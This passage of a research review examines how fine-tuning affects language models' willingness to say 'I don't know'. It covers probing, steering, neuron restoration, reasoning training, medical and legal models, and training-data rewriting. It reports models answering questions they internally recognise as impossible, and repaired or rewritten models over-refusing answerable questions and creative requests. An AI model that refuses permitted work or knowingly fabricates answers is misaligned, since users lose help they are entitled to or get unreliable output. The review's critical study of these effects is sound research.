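F1 can also be misleading. On a test with 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions, a model that declines 50 of the unanswerable questions and 5 of the answerable ones has an F1 of 0.65 and a refusal gap of 45 points. A model that declines all 200 has a slightly higher F1, 0.67, but a gap of zero.

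An unanswerable question also differs from one whose answer a model hasn't learned. "What is the capital of Toledo District?" has an answer, even if a given model hasn't learned it. A model could learn to recognize false premises and still make up an answer to a question like this one.

### Llama before and after fine-tuning

In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model that already declined some questions. They fine-tuned it on either HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, or the medical exam questions in MedMCQA. The model's honesty score, which measures whether it declines the right questions, fell substantially as it trained on HotpotQA.

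To find out what the HotpotQA model had lost, the team then trained it further on questions whose target response was "I don't know" whenever the model lacked the answer. Its honesty score recovered sharply after only 60 updates.

They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to separate answerable from unanswerable FalseQA questions. Probes trained on the original model still had a high AUROC on the fine-tuned model without retraining. Shi and colleagues concluded that the fine-tuned model still encoded the limits of its knowledge and had lost only the ability to express them.

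The study doesn't show that new facts caused the damage, because it did not sort the training questions by what Llama already knew. Both datasets train the model to give definite answers, and that practice might weaken the habit of abstaining even if the model already knew every answer.

### A readable signal may go unused

A probe can show that a model's activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it when deciding whether to answer. A false premise may also put unusual combinations of words in a question, and a probe can detect these without detecting anything about the model's knowledge. High AUROC on FalseQA is therefore weak evidence that the model can tell which real capitals it has never learned.

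Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied maths and code questions that are impossible by formal rules, such as the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. In 11 models with up to 70 billion parameters, a single direction in the activations separated possible from impossible questions with an average AUROC of 0.94. The models could still answer impossible questions with values such as "0". Du and Hu state that a signal that can be read from the activations need not affect what a model normally does.

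Strengthening the signal can change a model's behaviour. When Du and Hu pushed the activations along this direction, a technique called steering, the models treated impossible questions differently. In the clearest cases, the change was 33 to 52 percentage points larger than with a random direction. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) also reports that steering made models abstain.

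But the best direction for reading a property may be a poor one for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested both uses in three models, including the Llama model that Shi and colleagues fine-tuned. In their main tests, the best probe for truthfulness or sentiment was never the best steering direction.

They also steered the models towards "unknown" on PopQA's questions about real facts. Abstention rose by 18 to 44 points on errors where the model's answers varied from sample to sample, but by only 2 to 5 points on errors where the model kept repeating the same wrong answer. Even a signal that affects behaviour may therefore do little to prevent the false answers a model gives most consistently.

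*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) identified the components that determine whether a model answers or abstains. In the ten instruction-tuned models studied, these typically made up about 5% of all components. Those in earlier layers pushed towards an answer, and those in later layers pushed towards abstention, but often too weakly to reverse the decision. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

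This gives Shi's explanation a plausible mechanism, since fine-tuning on definite answers could strengthen the early push or weaken the late correction. But none of these steering and circuit studies compared a model before and after such training. A direct test would steer the fine-tuned Llama along a direction taken from the original model. If the fine-tuned model then declined more unanswerable questions without declining more answerable ones, that would show that the signal can be used to correct the model's behavior, not just read.

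*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in safety refusals. Probes still detected harmful requests in all 138 fine-tuned models tested, although 84 had become clearly more likely to comply with them.

### What 60 updates can teach

Fast recovery may not be good evidence that the habit survived, because a model might learn a new habit almost as quickly. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, trained the reasoning model Qwen3-4B for ten updates on a single question, which asked for the price of a payphone call but left out the initial rate. The model learned to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself that was instructed to abstain from unanswerable questions.

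On other unanswerable questions, abstention rose from 47.0% to 86.1%, while the model wrongly declined 3.2% of answerable questions, up from zero. When Li and Gu put the missing rate back into the training question, the gain disappeared. Probes trained on the original model had almost the same average AUROC before and after training (0.957 and 0.955).

These ten updates raised abstention far above its original level, so they did more than restore an earlier habit. Sixty updates could likewise have taught Llama a new connection between a signal it already had and the words "I don't know". Shi's result therefore supports the claim that useful information survived, but it doesn't show that the old habit also survived.

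*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) offers an approximate comparison with models that never had the habit. It used reinforcement learning to teach models to decline unanswerable maths problems. Two instruction-tuned models often reached a high refusal rate within 50 steps, while the base model Qwen2.5-7B took 100 to 150. Earlier training seems to help a model learn to refuse sooner, but a base model can also learn fairly quickly. These step counts aren't directly comparable with Llama's 60 updates because the training methods differ.

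Small changes to ordinary fine-tuning data can also make a model more or less likely to say "I don't know". *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewrote the answers in 2.5% of the training examples for four models. Abstention rose when the new answers declined the question and fell when they answered it. The effect was larger when examples were chosen by their estimated influence on abstention than when they were chosen at random.

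A model might also learn to refuse more often without learning when to refuse. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) applied R-Tuning, the relabelling method that Shi and colleagues used, to a small Qwen model. The model's score on the method's own abstention test rose from 14.7% to 92.8%. But after a correction for any general tendency to say yes or no, the model's statements about what it knew distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than before.

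The results for Llama suggest the same problem. After full retraining on the "I don't know" data, the HotpotQA model's F1 on NEC rose from 35 to 68, but its refusal gap shrank from 13.8 to 8.9 points. The model declined far more questions but was worse at selecting which ones to decline. Researchers could separate recovery from new learning by giving the base Llama model the same 60 updates and comparing how quickly both F1 and the refusal gap grow.

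### Restoring selected neurons

Shi and colleagues designed a repair called Honesty-Critical Neurons Restoration (HCNR), which returns some of the fine-tuned model's parameters to their values in the original chat model.

HCNR first estimates how much each neuron matters for honesty and for the new task. The importance score s is the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to the neuron's weights, computed separately on 128 honesty examples and 128 task examples. A neuron's priority for restoration is

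r = s_honesty × log(s_honesty / s_task)

A neuron that scores 4 for honesty and 1 for the task has a priority of 5.5, using natural logarithms. If it scored 4 for both, its priority would be zero. HCNR selects the top half of the neurons in each layer, then keeps the 40% of layers in which fine-tuning changed the selected neurons most. It therefore restores about 20% of the parameters.

Restored neurons may not work well with neighbours that still have their fine-tuned values. HCNR therefore adjusts the restored neurons to bring each layer's output on the honesty examples closer to the original model's. The whole repair took about four minutes on one processor, compared with almost nine for retraining on "I don't know" examples.

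The table gives averages over FalseQA, NEC, RefuNQ, SelfAware and KUQ, another set of questions with and without known answers. Each cell shows the result for the HotpotQA model, then for the MedMCQA model. ORPO is a form of preference training.

| Method | F1 | Refusal gap (points) | Accuracy on the new task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 52.0; 57.2 | 31.1; 34.6 | 30.7; 10.3 |
| "I don't know" retraining | 70.6; 67.0 | 33.4; 23.7 | 27.1; 9.6 |
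| ORPO | 70.3; 70.1 | 39.9; 44.0 | 29.6; 10.1 |
| HCNR | 72.8; 73.0 | 42.6; 46.2 | 30.3; 10.3 |

HCNR had the best average F1 and refusal gap, with almost no loss of accuracy on the new task. Prompting was not an adequate substitute, because putting examples of suitable uncertainty in the prompt lowered the HotpotQA model's average F1 to 25.6.

But the averages hide how often the repaired model refuses. If a test has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, and the model declines a share a of the first and u of the second, then

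F1 = 2u / (1 + u + a) and refusal gap = u − a

These two equations give both refusal rates from the published scores. FalseQA, NEC and RefuNQ appear to be balanced in this way, because a method that made the model decline almost everything had an F1 of about 67 on each. The table shows the estimated rates for the HotpotQA model, first for unanswerable questions and then for answerable ones.

| Test | No repair | "I don't know" retraining | HCNR |
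|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 50%; 26% | 86%; 65% | 89%; 71% |
| NEC | 24%; 10% | 98%; 89% | 82%; 46% |
| RefuNQ | 20%; 3% | 83%; 51% | 79%; 41% |

On this estimate, the repaired model declines between 41% and 71% of the answerable questions. Some of these refusals may be appropriate, since an 8-billion-parameter model won't know every answer. But the repair made the model less selective on FalseQA, where the refusal gap fell from 23.3 to 17.6 points.

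The paper's abstract states that HCNR "effectively recovers 33.25% of the compromised honesty". Calculating the share of the honesty lost in fine-tuning that HCNR recovered requires the original model's scores, which the main results don't include. The figure is close to the average relative gain in F1 over the unrepaired models, which was 40% for HotpotQA and 28% for MedMCQA. If that is its source, it measures improvement over the unrepaired models, not that share.

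Tests of HCNR's parts show that restoring the chosen neurons produced only part of the gains. Without the correction, the HotpotQA model's refusal gap was 33.1 points, two points above the unrepaired model. With the correction but randomly chosen neurons, the gap was 36.3 points, compared with 42.6 for the full method.

The repair is still better evidence than the 60 updates are that fine-tuning had displaced something useful, because much of the change comes from restoring old parameters. It can't show whether fine-tuning damaged the model's self-knowledge or the expression of that knowledge, since the restored neurons could have carried either.

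### Training models to reason

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before their final answer. Developers often train them with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Like the accuracy tests that Kalai and colleagues criticised, this training often gives no credit for "I don't know". *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that this favours answering over declining across the whole range of training problems.

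Shi, Zhao and Song trained four models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, and all four then refused to answer less often. On unanswerable maths word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%, even though the prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave a reward of 1 for declining those. The same model now declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy on the answerable problems in GSM8K was 85%, compared with 90% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the smallest model, barely changed when 10% of the training problems were unanswerable and needed 30%.

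Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also declined 99% of SelfAware's unanswerable questions, which suggests the habit spread beyond maths. But the team tested answerable questions only in maths, so they could not rule out that the model was declining nearly every factual question, including ones it could answer.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of cases, with 20 datasets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question is how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, with the dog's weight left out. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average than the chat models they were built from.

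That figure comes from only two pairs of models, though it is often cited as a drawback of reasoning training in general. Both reasoning models were made by supervised fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either.

Kirichenko and colleagues came closer to separating the effects of each training stage by testing Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after every stage. Abstention generally rose with supervised fine-tuning and then preference training, but fell with reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The main exception was questions with missing context, where abstention dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, possibly because the training data contained few such questions. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore build the habit of saying "I don't know" as well as weaken it. Reasoning models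 can also have this habit, as gpt-5-thinking-mini's results on SimpleQA showed.

In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared 12 reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts. They measured factual accuracy, not abstention, and estimated confidence from agreement among ten samples. The last column gives one model from each group.

| Reasoning training | Change in TriviaQA accuracy | ECE without and with reasoning training |
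|---|---|---|
| SFT, then reinforcement learning (4 models) | 2.2 to 4.0 points higher | 0.146; 0.120 |
| Reinforcement learning only (3 models) | 5.6 to 29.9 points lower | 0.114; 0.156 |
| SFT only (5 models) | From 16.0 points lower to 1.7 higher | 0.110; 0.183 |

The combined pipeline looks best, but the models also differed in training data, size and developer. Three of the four models in the first row were compared with a chat model or with the same model with reasoning switched off, while those in the other rows were mostly compared with base models. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a proper test would train the models under controlled conditions.

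Lower accuracy also doesn't always mean more false claims. In about 18% of its wrong SimpleQA responses, DeepMath-Zero, whose only fine-tuning was reinforcement learning, repeated the same flawed reasoning in a loop, which can end without any answer.

Yao and colleagues also reported that training with only one of the two methods partly removed information about uncertainty from the models' activations. This finding would conflict with Shi's probe results, but the numbers behind it are doubtful. Nine of the ten probe accuracies are identical to the models' own accuracies on TriviaQA. One of those nine is 15.5%, even though a probe that labelled every answer from that model "wrong" would have been right 84.5% of the time.

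Models' written reasoning shows more directly that they can notice a problem with a question and still answer it. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models recognize internally that a problem can't be solved but fail to abstain.

Li and Gu found that Qwen3-4B pointed out the flaw in nearly four out of five unanswerable questions, but then answered 42.7% of those anyway. After the ten updates on the payphone question, this fell to 4.5%. The model had stated the problem in its own reasoning, so it clearly failed to act on information it already had. However, a missing call rate is visible in the question, while nothing in a question about Toledo District shows that a model never learned the district's capital. Li and Gu acknowledge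 that their method won't help with factual errors when neither the model's activations nor its prompted copy shows any uncertainty.

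## Whether models specialised in medicine and law fabricate more

The controlled experiments used trivia questions and invented people and towns. Developers who adapt a model to a profession train it on journal articles, exam questions or company documents, which mix familiar facts with new ones. If the new facts have the same harmful effect in this training, a medical model should make more false claims than the general model it came from, even about medicine.

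### General models against medical ones

One result seems to show that medical models fabricate more. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) tested seven general-purpose models and four medical ones on seven tasks. The median share of responses without a hallucination was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. The study's test statistic implies that the general model scored higher in 27 of the 28 pairings of a general model with a medical one.

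But the analysis compares two groups of models, not each medical model with its own base. The general group included Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's strongest models. An earlier version of the study compared models from OpenAI and Google with PMC-LLaMA, MedAlpaca-13B and AlphaCare-13B, three medical models built on Meta's much smaller Llama models, but did not include any original Llama model. Some of its tasks would favour a large model regardless of medical training, such as giving an article's title from its identification number in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers.

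Physicians who audited the remaining hallucinations attributed 64–72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than gaps in knowledge. A model that reasons less well would therefore do worse on these tasks even if it lost no knowledge during fine-tuning.

*Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) repeats the two medians and attributes the gap to fine-tuning on narrow clinical data. It argues that a general difference in performance can't explain the gap, because the two groups had similar overall scores (88.7% for medical models and 85.2% for general ones). Other differences between the groups, such as the age and size of the base models, could still explain it.

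The age of the base model is also a problem in *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026). The paper reports hallucination rates of 45% for the medical model BioMistral-7B, 56% for Meditron-7B and 57% for PMC-LLaMA-7B, which are also medical, against 21% for the general Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The four are similar in size, but the medical models started from Mistral 7B, Llama 2 and the original Llama, all older than Llama 3.1. On MedMCQA exam questions, the rate was 71% for both Meditron and PMC-LLaMA. If every wrong choice counts as a hallucination, these two barely beat random guessing, which is wrong 75% of the time with four options, so they may never have been able to do the task.

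### Medical models against their own base models

In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) compared each of ten medical language models with the model it was made from. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters. Some questions tested medical knowledge, and others required reading a clinical note. For each model separately, they searched up to 110 combinations of prompt format and solved examples and kept the best. They counted a win or a loss only when the difference in accuracy was statistically significant.

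The table shows how often the medical model won, tied and lost, as a percentage of all combinations of model pair and dataset. In the last column, the models could choose only among the answer options.

| Test | Free answer: win, tie, loss | Answer options only: win, tie, loss |
|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, no examples | 9.0; 56.2; 34.8 | 16.9; 68.5; 14.6 |
| Medical knowledge, three examples | 12.4; 49.4; 38.2 | 11.2; 74.2; 14.6 |
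| Clinical notes, no examples | 28.0; 36.0; 36.0 | 34.7; 37.3; 28.0 |
| Clinical notes, three examples | 26.7; 16.7; 56.7 | 33.3; 23.3; 43.3 |

With free answers, the medical models lost to their base models more often than they won on every test. Requiring them to pick an option more than halved their losses on medical knowledge and left wins and losses nearly even. Much of the apparent damage was therefore a failure to give a usable answer, not errors in medical knowledge. BioMedGPT-LM-7B, the extreme case, often refused or wrote irrelevant text when asked about clinical notes. Answering freely without examples, it lost to its base model on every dataset, but it won on half of them when it had to pick an option.

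*Med-HEAL* (2026) reports a similar problem with BioMistral, which often produced unrelated biomedical text when told to criticise an earlier answer. Long discharge notes also nearly filled its 4,000-token context window, leaving little room for instructions. A study that counts this unrelated text as hallucination will overstate how much the model fabricates.

The choice of prompt can change which model appears better. When Jeong and colleagues chose the prompt to suit only the medical model and ignored statistical significance, the medical models' win rate on knowledge questions asked without examples rose from 9.0% to 74.2%.

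The choice of base model can probably also change the result. Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024), in *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem not to be Superior to Generalist Models*, tested models on multiple-choice cases from two medical journals. BioMistral scored 28% and 37%, while Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 scored 52% and 46%. But BioMistral's developers had started from version 0.1. Against that version, Jeong and colleagues found that BioMistral won on 31% of the medical knowledge datasets without examples in the prompt and 46% with them, and lost on none. The two teams used different questions, so the base model may not explain all of the difference in their results, but we can't isolate the effect of medical training by comparing BioMistral with a later release.

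All these scores measure accuracy. Dorfner and colleagues also tested fabrication more directly, using a part of the LongHealth benchmark that checks whether a model recognises that a fictional patient's record lacks the information requested. OpenBioLLM-70B did worse on this test than Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the model it came from, but JSL-MedMNX-7B, another medical model, did better than its Mistral base. Medical training evidently doesn't make models consistently better or worse at recognising missing information.

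### How much new knowledge each method adds

Part of the inconsistency may come from grouping together different kinds of training. Developers made Meditron and BioMistral by continued pretraining on PubMed articles and, for Meditron, clinical guidelines. This exposes a model to a huge number of facts as running text but doesn't train it to answer questions. Dang's experiments with invented people showed that new facts can do damage in this form too. But the facts in the PubMed articles may not all be new to the model, since, as Jeong and colleagues point out, the base model may already have trained on the same articles.

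SFT on question-answer pairs is closer to the PaLM 2 experiment. Med42 was trained on medical exam questions and flashcards, mixed with general conversations. Such training could make a model less likely to abstain, as training on MedMCQA did with Llama. It can also teach a base model to answer in the right format. With no solved examples in the prompt, Clinical-Camel-70B, whose training data included conversations, beat its base model, Llama 2 70B, on seven of eight clinical-note datasets. Llama 2 70B had no instruction tuning and may simply have failed to answer in the right format. When both models were given three solved examples, Clinical-Camel won on none of the three datasets that could be tested this way and lost on two.

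Dorfner and colleagues suggest that models adapted only by SFT declined less. But they count OpenBioLLM-8B among these models, and it scored 30% on one journal's cases, compared with 64% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. According to Jeong and colleagues, OpenBioLLM-8B also had a different starting point, the version of Llama 3 8B without instruction tuning. Neither team sorted the training facts by what the base model already knew, so their results don't show whether models that learned more new facts declined more.

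The clearest increase in fabrication comes from a LoRA adapter trained on a small dataset, even though such an adapter can store far fewer new facts. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for one epoch on about 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing, using QLoRA, a version of LoRA that compresses the original weights to save memory. They had the original and fine-tuned models summarise 120 texts that contained no absolute amounts, such as revenue in dollars. The original model invented a currency amount in 0.8% of its summaries, and the fine-tuned model did so in 96.7%.

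One of the texts reported that a company's data-centre revenue had grown by 142%. The fine-tuned model gave growth of 13%, revenue of USD 1.3 billion and operating cash flow of USD 1,038 million. It used the words "operating cash flow of USD" in 97% of its summaries across all 240 texts in the study, including those with figures.

This comparison uses the right base model and finds a very large effect, but the failure differs from the one in the PaLM 2 experiment because the model was given the source text and didn't need to recall anything. Li and Liu call it template injection, meaning that the model inserts stock figures from its training whatever the input contains. This looks much like the blind guess that Kang and colleagues described, in which a model with no figure to report gives the kind of figure its training answers usually had. If so, the form of those answers caused the errors,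 and new facts may have contributed little.

Li and Liu also conclude that further training on financial questions and calculations makes fabrication worse. But the fabrication rate fell slightly, to 90.0%, on texts without amounts. The increase came from texts with amounts, where the automatic detector was less reliable. It flagged 35% of the original model's summaries of real company filings with amounts, although the team found the flagged figures in the source.

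A second adapter study provides much less evidence. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-chat on 1,260 questions and answers about a new software library. The tuned model got 18% of the test questions wrong, but there is no score for the original chat model to compare this with. Since the library was new, the original might well have done worse.

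### The legal evidence

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested the general-use releases of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. People sometimes cite it as evidence against fine-tuning models for law, but it tested no legal models, and it lists specialised fine-tuning among the methods that might reduce legal hallucinations.

The study does provide a baseline. On direct questions about randomly chosen US federal cases, the models hallucinated between 58% (GPT-4) and 88% (Llama 2) of the time. They did better on prominent cases and on cases from higher courts. GPT-4 always named the right court for Supreme Court cases but named the wrong one for 83% of cases from district courts, the lowest level. All four models were overconfident, with an ECE ranging from 0.06 for PaLM 2 to 0.42 for Llama 2.

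Therefore, if a legal model got 60% of such questions wrong, its base model would have to be tested before the errors could be blamed on fine-tuning. The results do suggest looking for harm where a firm trains a model on its own district court cases, since this would add the kind of facts that general models are least accurate on.

### When domain training helps

The strongest evidence for specialised training comes from Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), which compares the MedGemma medical models with the Gemma 3 models they are based on. To teach the models medical text, Google trained them on a larger model's answers and token probabilities, using medical question sets and 200,000 synthetic questions, and then applied reinforcement learning. For the 4-billion-parameter version, Google also mixed medical images into Gemma's original training data at a weight of 10%, so most of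 the data in that stage was general.

On tests not used in training, MedGemma scored 2.6–10% higher than Gemma 3 on questions about medical images and 10.8% higher on a simulated multi-step clinical task. Further fine-tuning halved its errors in retrieving information from electronic health records. Google reports that MedGemma also kept Gemma's general abilities.

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* found that medical models, including MedGemma, gave hallucination-free responses only 29–62% of the time. This doesn't contradict Google's figures, because a medical model can be better than Gemma 3 and still much worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only the comparison with Gemma 3 helps show what medical training does. However, Google was reporting on its own model, and its figures mostly measure accuracy rather than how often the model invents an answer.

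Jeong and colleagues found a smaller benefit in a fairer comparison. They fine-tuned both models in each pair on the same medical questions, which gave both the same practice with the format. The medical models then won on 54% of the knowledge datasets and lost on none, although the average gain was 1.6 percentage points. On clinical notes, 91% of the comparisons were ties. A little training on the task stopped the medical models from losing as often as they had before, which suggests that their problem was more in using knowledge than in having permanently lost it.

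### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test would start with several copies of one base model. Researchers would train one copy on medical articles, another on questions and answers about the same facts, and a third on those questions and answers through a LoRA adapter. Each would have a control copy trained in the same format for the same number of steps, but on medical facts the base model already knew. Researchers would then instruction-tune all the copies in the same way, so that none had an advantage in following prompts. They would also give every copy the same context length and access to documents, and spend equal effort on finding a good prompt for each.

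They would also sort the medical facts with SliCK before training. After training, they would measure forgetting errors on held-out known facts and unfounded answers to questions about invented drugs, and count unusable text separately. If a copy trained on new facts made more forgetting errors than its control, the laboratory effect would extend to medicine.

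## Filtering, rewriting and relabelling the training data

If training on unknown facts causes hallucination, a developer can try to keep those facts out of the training data. This is simple for single-fact questions, because the developer can label each one with SliCK and drop it if it is Unknown. Such filtering protected PaLM 2's accuracy during long training, though it may make calibration worse. Ordinary chat data are harder to filter, because one answer can contain dozens of claims and the model may know only some of them.

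*Stick to What You Know* found that known and unknown claims often appear in the same answer. It split 3,467 OpenAssistant answers into 64,301 claims, about 18.5 per answer, and estimated that the Qwen 3 4B base model did not know 13% of them. Dropping every answer with at least one unknown claim would discard about two-thirds of the answers to remove that 13% of claims.

It is also harder to test whether the model knows a claim from a long answer. SliCK has a fixed question and checks whether the model's answer exactly matches "Punta Gorda". A claim in the middle of an explanation has no question attached, and the model could express it correctly in many ways. Some of the knowledge an answer requires is not stated in it. To write a haiku, for example, a model has to know that the form has three lines.

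A fact-checker alone can't filter the training data, because the developer wants to remove claims that are new to the model, whether or not they are true.

### Four ways to fit answers to a model

The study compares four methods of knowledge-aligned SFT, or fine-tuning on answers that contain only claims within the base model's existing knowledge. Each method produces a different version of the OpenAssistant data, and the training settings are the same for all four.

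**FLAME** (Lin et al., 2024) replaces human answers with the model's own when a prompt calls for factual knowledge. A classifier identifies these prompts, and the base model answers each one after seeing a few similar prompts with their answers. Developers then use the new answers as training targets. Other prompts, such as requests to summarise a text, keep their human answers. The method assumes that a model's own answers contain only what it knows, but base models guess, so FLAME can train a model on its own guesses. It also discards any fact in the human answer that the model knew but didn't mention.

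**UNIT**, from Wu and colleagues (2025), splits the human answer into claims, estimates the probability the model assigns to each in context, and removes those below a threshold, keeping the rest of the answer. This takes little compute, but token probabilities depend on the surrounding text, as Kim and Kang found. A model may therefore assign a low probability to a fact it has learned because the wording is unusual.

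**Evidence Rewrite** adds fact-checking to FLAME. The base model writes an answer and then expands it. GPT-4o-mini splits the result into claims, checks each one against passages from Wikipedia, and writes a new answer using only the supported claims. If too few claims remain, it writes a refusal. This removes false guesses but keeps guesses that happen to be correct.

**Recall Rewrite** starts from the human answer and tests whether the base model can recall each claim:

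1. GPT-5-mini splits the answer into claims and sets aside those that need no factual knowledge, such as opinions.
2. It writes five questions about each remaining claim.
3. The base model answers each question twice, at temperature 0.5.
4. GPT-5-mini judges whether each of the ten answers supports the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated to it.
5. The claim counts as known if at least two questions have a supporting answer and no more than two have a contradicting one.
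6. GPT-5-mini removes the unknown claims and leaves the rest of the answer as close to the original as it can. If too little is left, it writes a refusal.

### The recall rule applied to one claim

In one OpenAssistant example, a person explains what dark matter is and writes that it makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. GPT-5-mini wrote five questions about this figure, and all ten of Qwen's answers gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy, not of matter alone.

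The claim fails both parts of the rule, because none of the five questions had a supporting answer and all of them had a contradicting one. Recall Rewrite therefore deleted the sentence with the figure and kept the definition of dark matter. The deleted claim is true, but training on it would have taught Qwen a fact it could not recall.

The rule's result depends heavily on which questions are asked. Another answer stated that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. Seven of Qwen's ten answers supported this, and nine gave the right year. But three questions each produced one answer with the wrong city, and the rule allows only two such questions, so Recall Rewrite removed the claim. It kept a nearly identical claim, that the capital moved from Kraków to Warsaw in 1596. Only four answers supported that claim, but the other six were unrelated and did not contradict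 it.

Across the whole dataset, 5% of the removed claims had at least six supporting answers, and 19% had no contradicting answer. Recall Rewrite therefore probably treats some known facts as unknown because the questions failed to draw them out of the model.

### Fewer false claims and fewer true ones

The team trained Qwen 3 4B on each version of the data and asked it for biographies of 500 people. An automatic checker then compared each claim with the person's Wikipedia page. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

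| Training data | Refusals | Supported claims | Share supported | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | about 9,000 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | about 9,800 |
| UNIT | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | about 6,100 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | about 5,000 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | about 2,000 |

FLAME did not help, which suggests that a model's own answers do not reliably show what it knows. Recall Rewrite raised the share of supported claims the most, from 36.0% to 56.2%, and removed about 7,000 unsupported claims. But it halved the number of supported claims, and the model refused to write about half of the people. UNIT raised the share by nine percentage points and lost almost no supported claims.

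The better choice depends on how harmful a false claim is. Suppose a supported claim earns one point and an unsupported one loses L points. Recall Rewrite scores higher than the original data if L is above about 0.36, but it scores higher than UNIT only if L is above about 0.60. L is probably above 0.60 for a reader who will rely on a biography, but it may be lower for someone collecting leads to check.

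The pattern was similar but weaker on WildHalu, a set of 500 people, places, products and other subjects, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. Recall Rewrite raised the share of supported claims from 76.6% to 84.2% but reduced the number of supported claims from 8,059 to 6,157. UNIT reached 81.2%, with slightly more supported claims than the original data. Recall Rewrite did little harm to general ability, with an average score of 68.9 on tests of coding, mathematics, instruction following and common misconceptions, compared with 69.8 for the original data.

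Recall Rewrite also worked on OLMo 3 7B, raising the share of supported claims in its biographies from 37.3% to 47.3%. But the developers' release reached 51.8% and made more supported claims (4,860 against 3,730). It had gone through SFT on different data, then preference training and reinforcement learning. Later training stages can evidently make a model more reliable with a smaller loss of true claims, although this comparison doesn't isolate their effect.

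### Scoring refusals as correct

The study also reports FActScore, the average share of supported claims per response, and counts each refusal as fully supported. On biographies, FActScore rose from 34.1 with the original data to 76.4 with Recall Rewrite. Counting refusals this way makes the method look better than it is, since a model that refused all 500 requests would score 100. The 252 refusals contribute 50.4 of the 76.4 points, and the 248 biographies the model wrote average only about 52. *Stick to What You Know* warns against taking the higher score to mean better writing at the same coverage.

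Although the 56.2% figure leaves out refusals, about 12 points of the 20-point rise came from the model declining to write about people it knew little about, and about 8 came from more accurate biographies. On the 248 people both models wrote about, the model trained on the original data averaged 14.7 true claims and 15.6 false ones (49% true), while the Recall Rewrite model averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false (56% true).

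Most of these refusals were sensible. For 224 of the 252 people, fewer than 40% of the other model's claims were true. For example, the other model described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had competed in Eurovision. Refusals on WildHalu were less reliable. Eight of the 55 concerned subjects that the other model had mostly got right, including the blood thinner Lovenox, about which it made 21 true claims and no false ones.

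Recall Rewrite also increased over-refusal on NEC, RefuNQ and FalseQA, which mix answerable and unanswerable questions. Based on the published precision and recall, refusals of answerable questions roughly doubled, from 12% to 27% on NEC, from 24% to 47% on RefuNQ and from 12% to 23% on FalseQA. Refusals of unanswerable questions also rose, and the refusal gap grew by 8 points on NEC and 5 on RefuNQ but shrank by 4 on FalseQA.

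Poor rewriting explains some of the over-refusal. GPT-5-mini turned 302 of the training answers into refusals. In seven of these it had removed no claims, and one of the seven was a response to a logic puzzle that needed no outside facts. The trained model then refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing. Forbidding the rewriter to refuse when it has removed nothing would fix the clearest cases.

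### Separating the known claims from the refusals

Recall Rewrite removes unknown claims and adds refusals, and a further test suggests that the refusals matter a great deal. When the training data followed the same recall rule but kept only 100 refusals instead of 302, the model refused 66 biographies instead of 252. Its share of supported claims fell from 56.2% to 43.9%, slightly below UNIT's. More than half of the improvement over the original data therefore depended on about 200 additional refusals.

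But refusals alone were not enough. In another test, the team kept the prompts and the numbers of ordinary answers (1,777) and refusals (302) fixed, and varied only the share of factual claims in the ordinary answers that were within the base model's knowledge.

| Known share of factual claims in training | Biographies refused | Supported claims in biographies | Share supported, biographies | Share supported, WildHalu |
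|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% | 84.7% |
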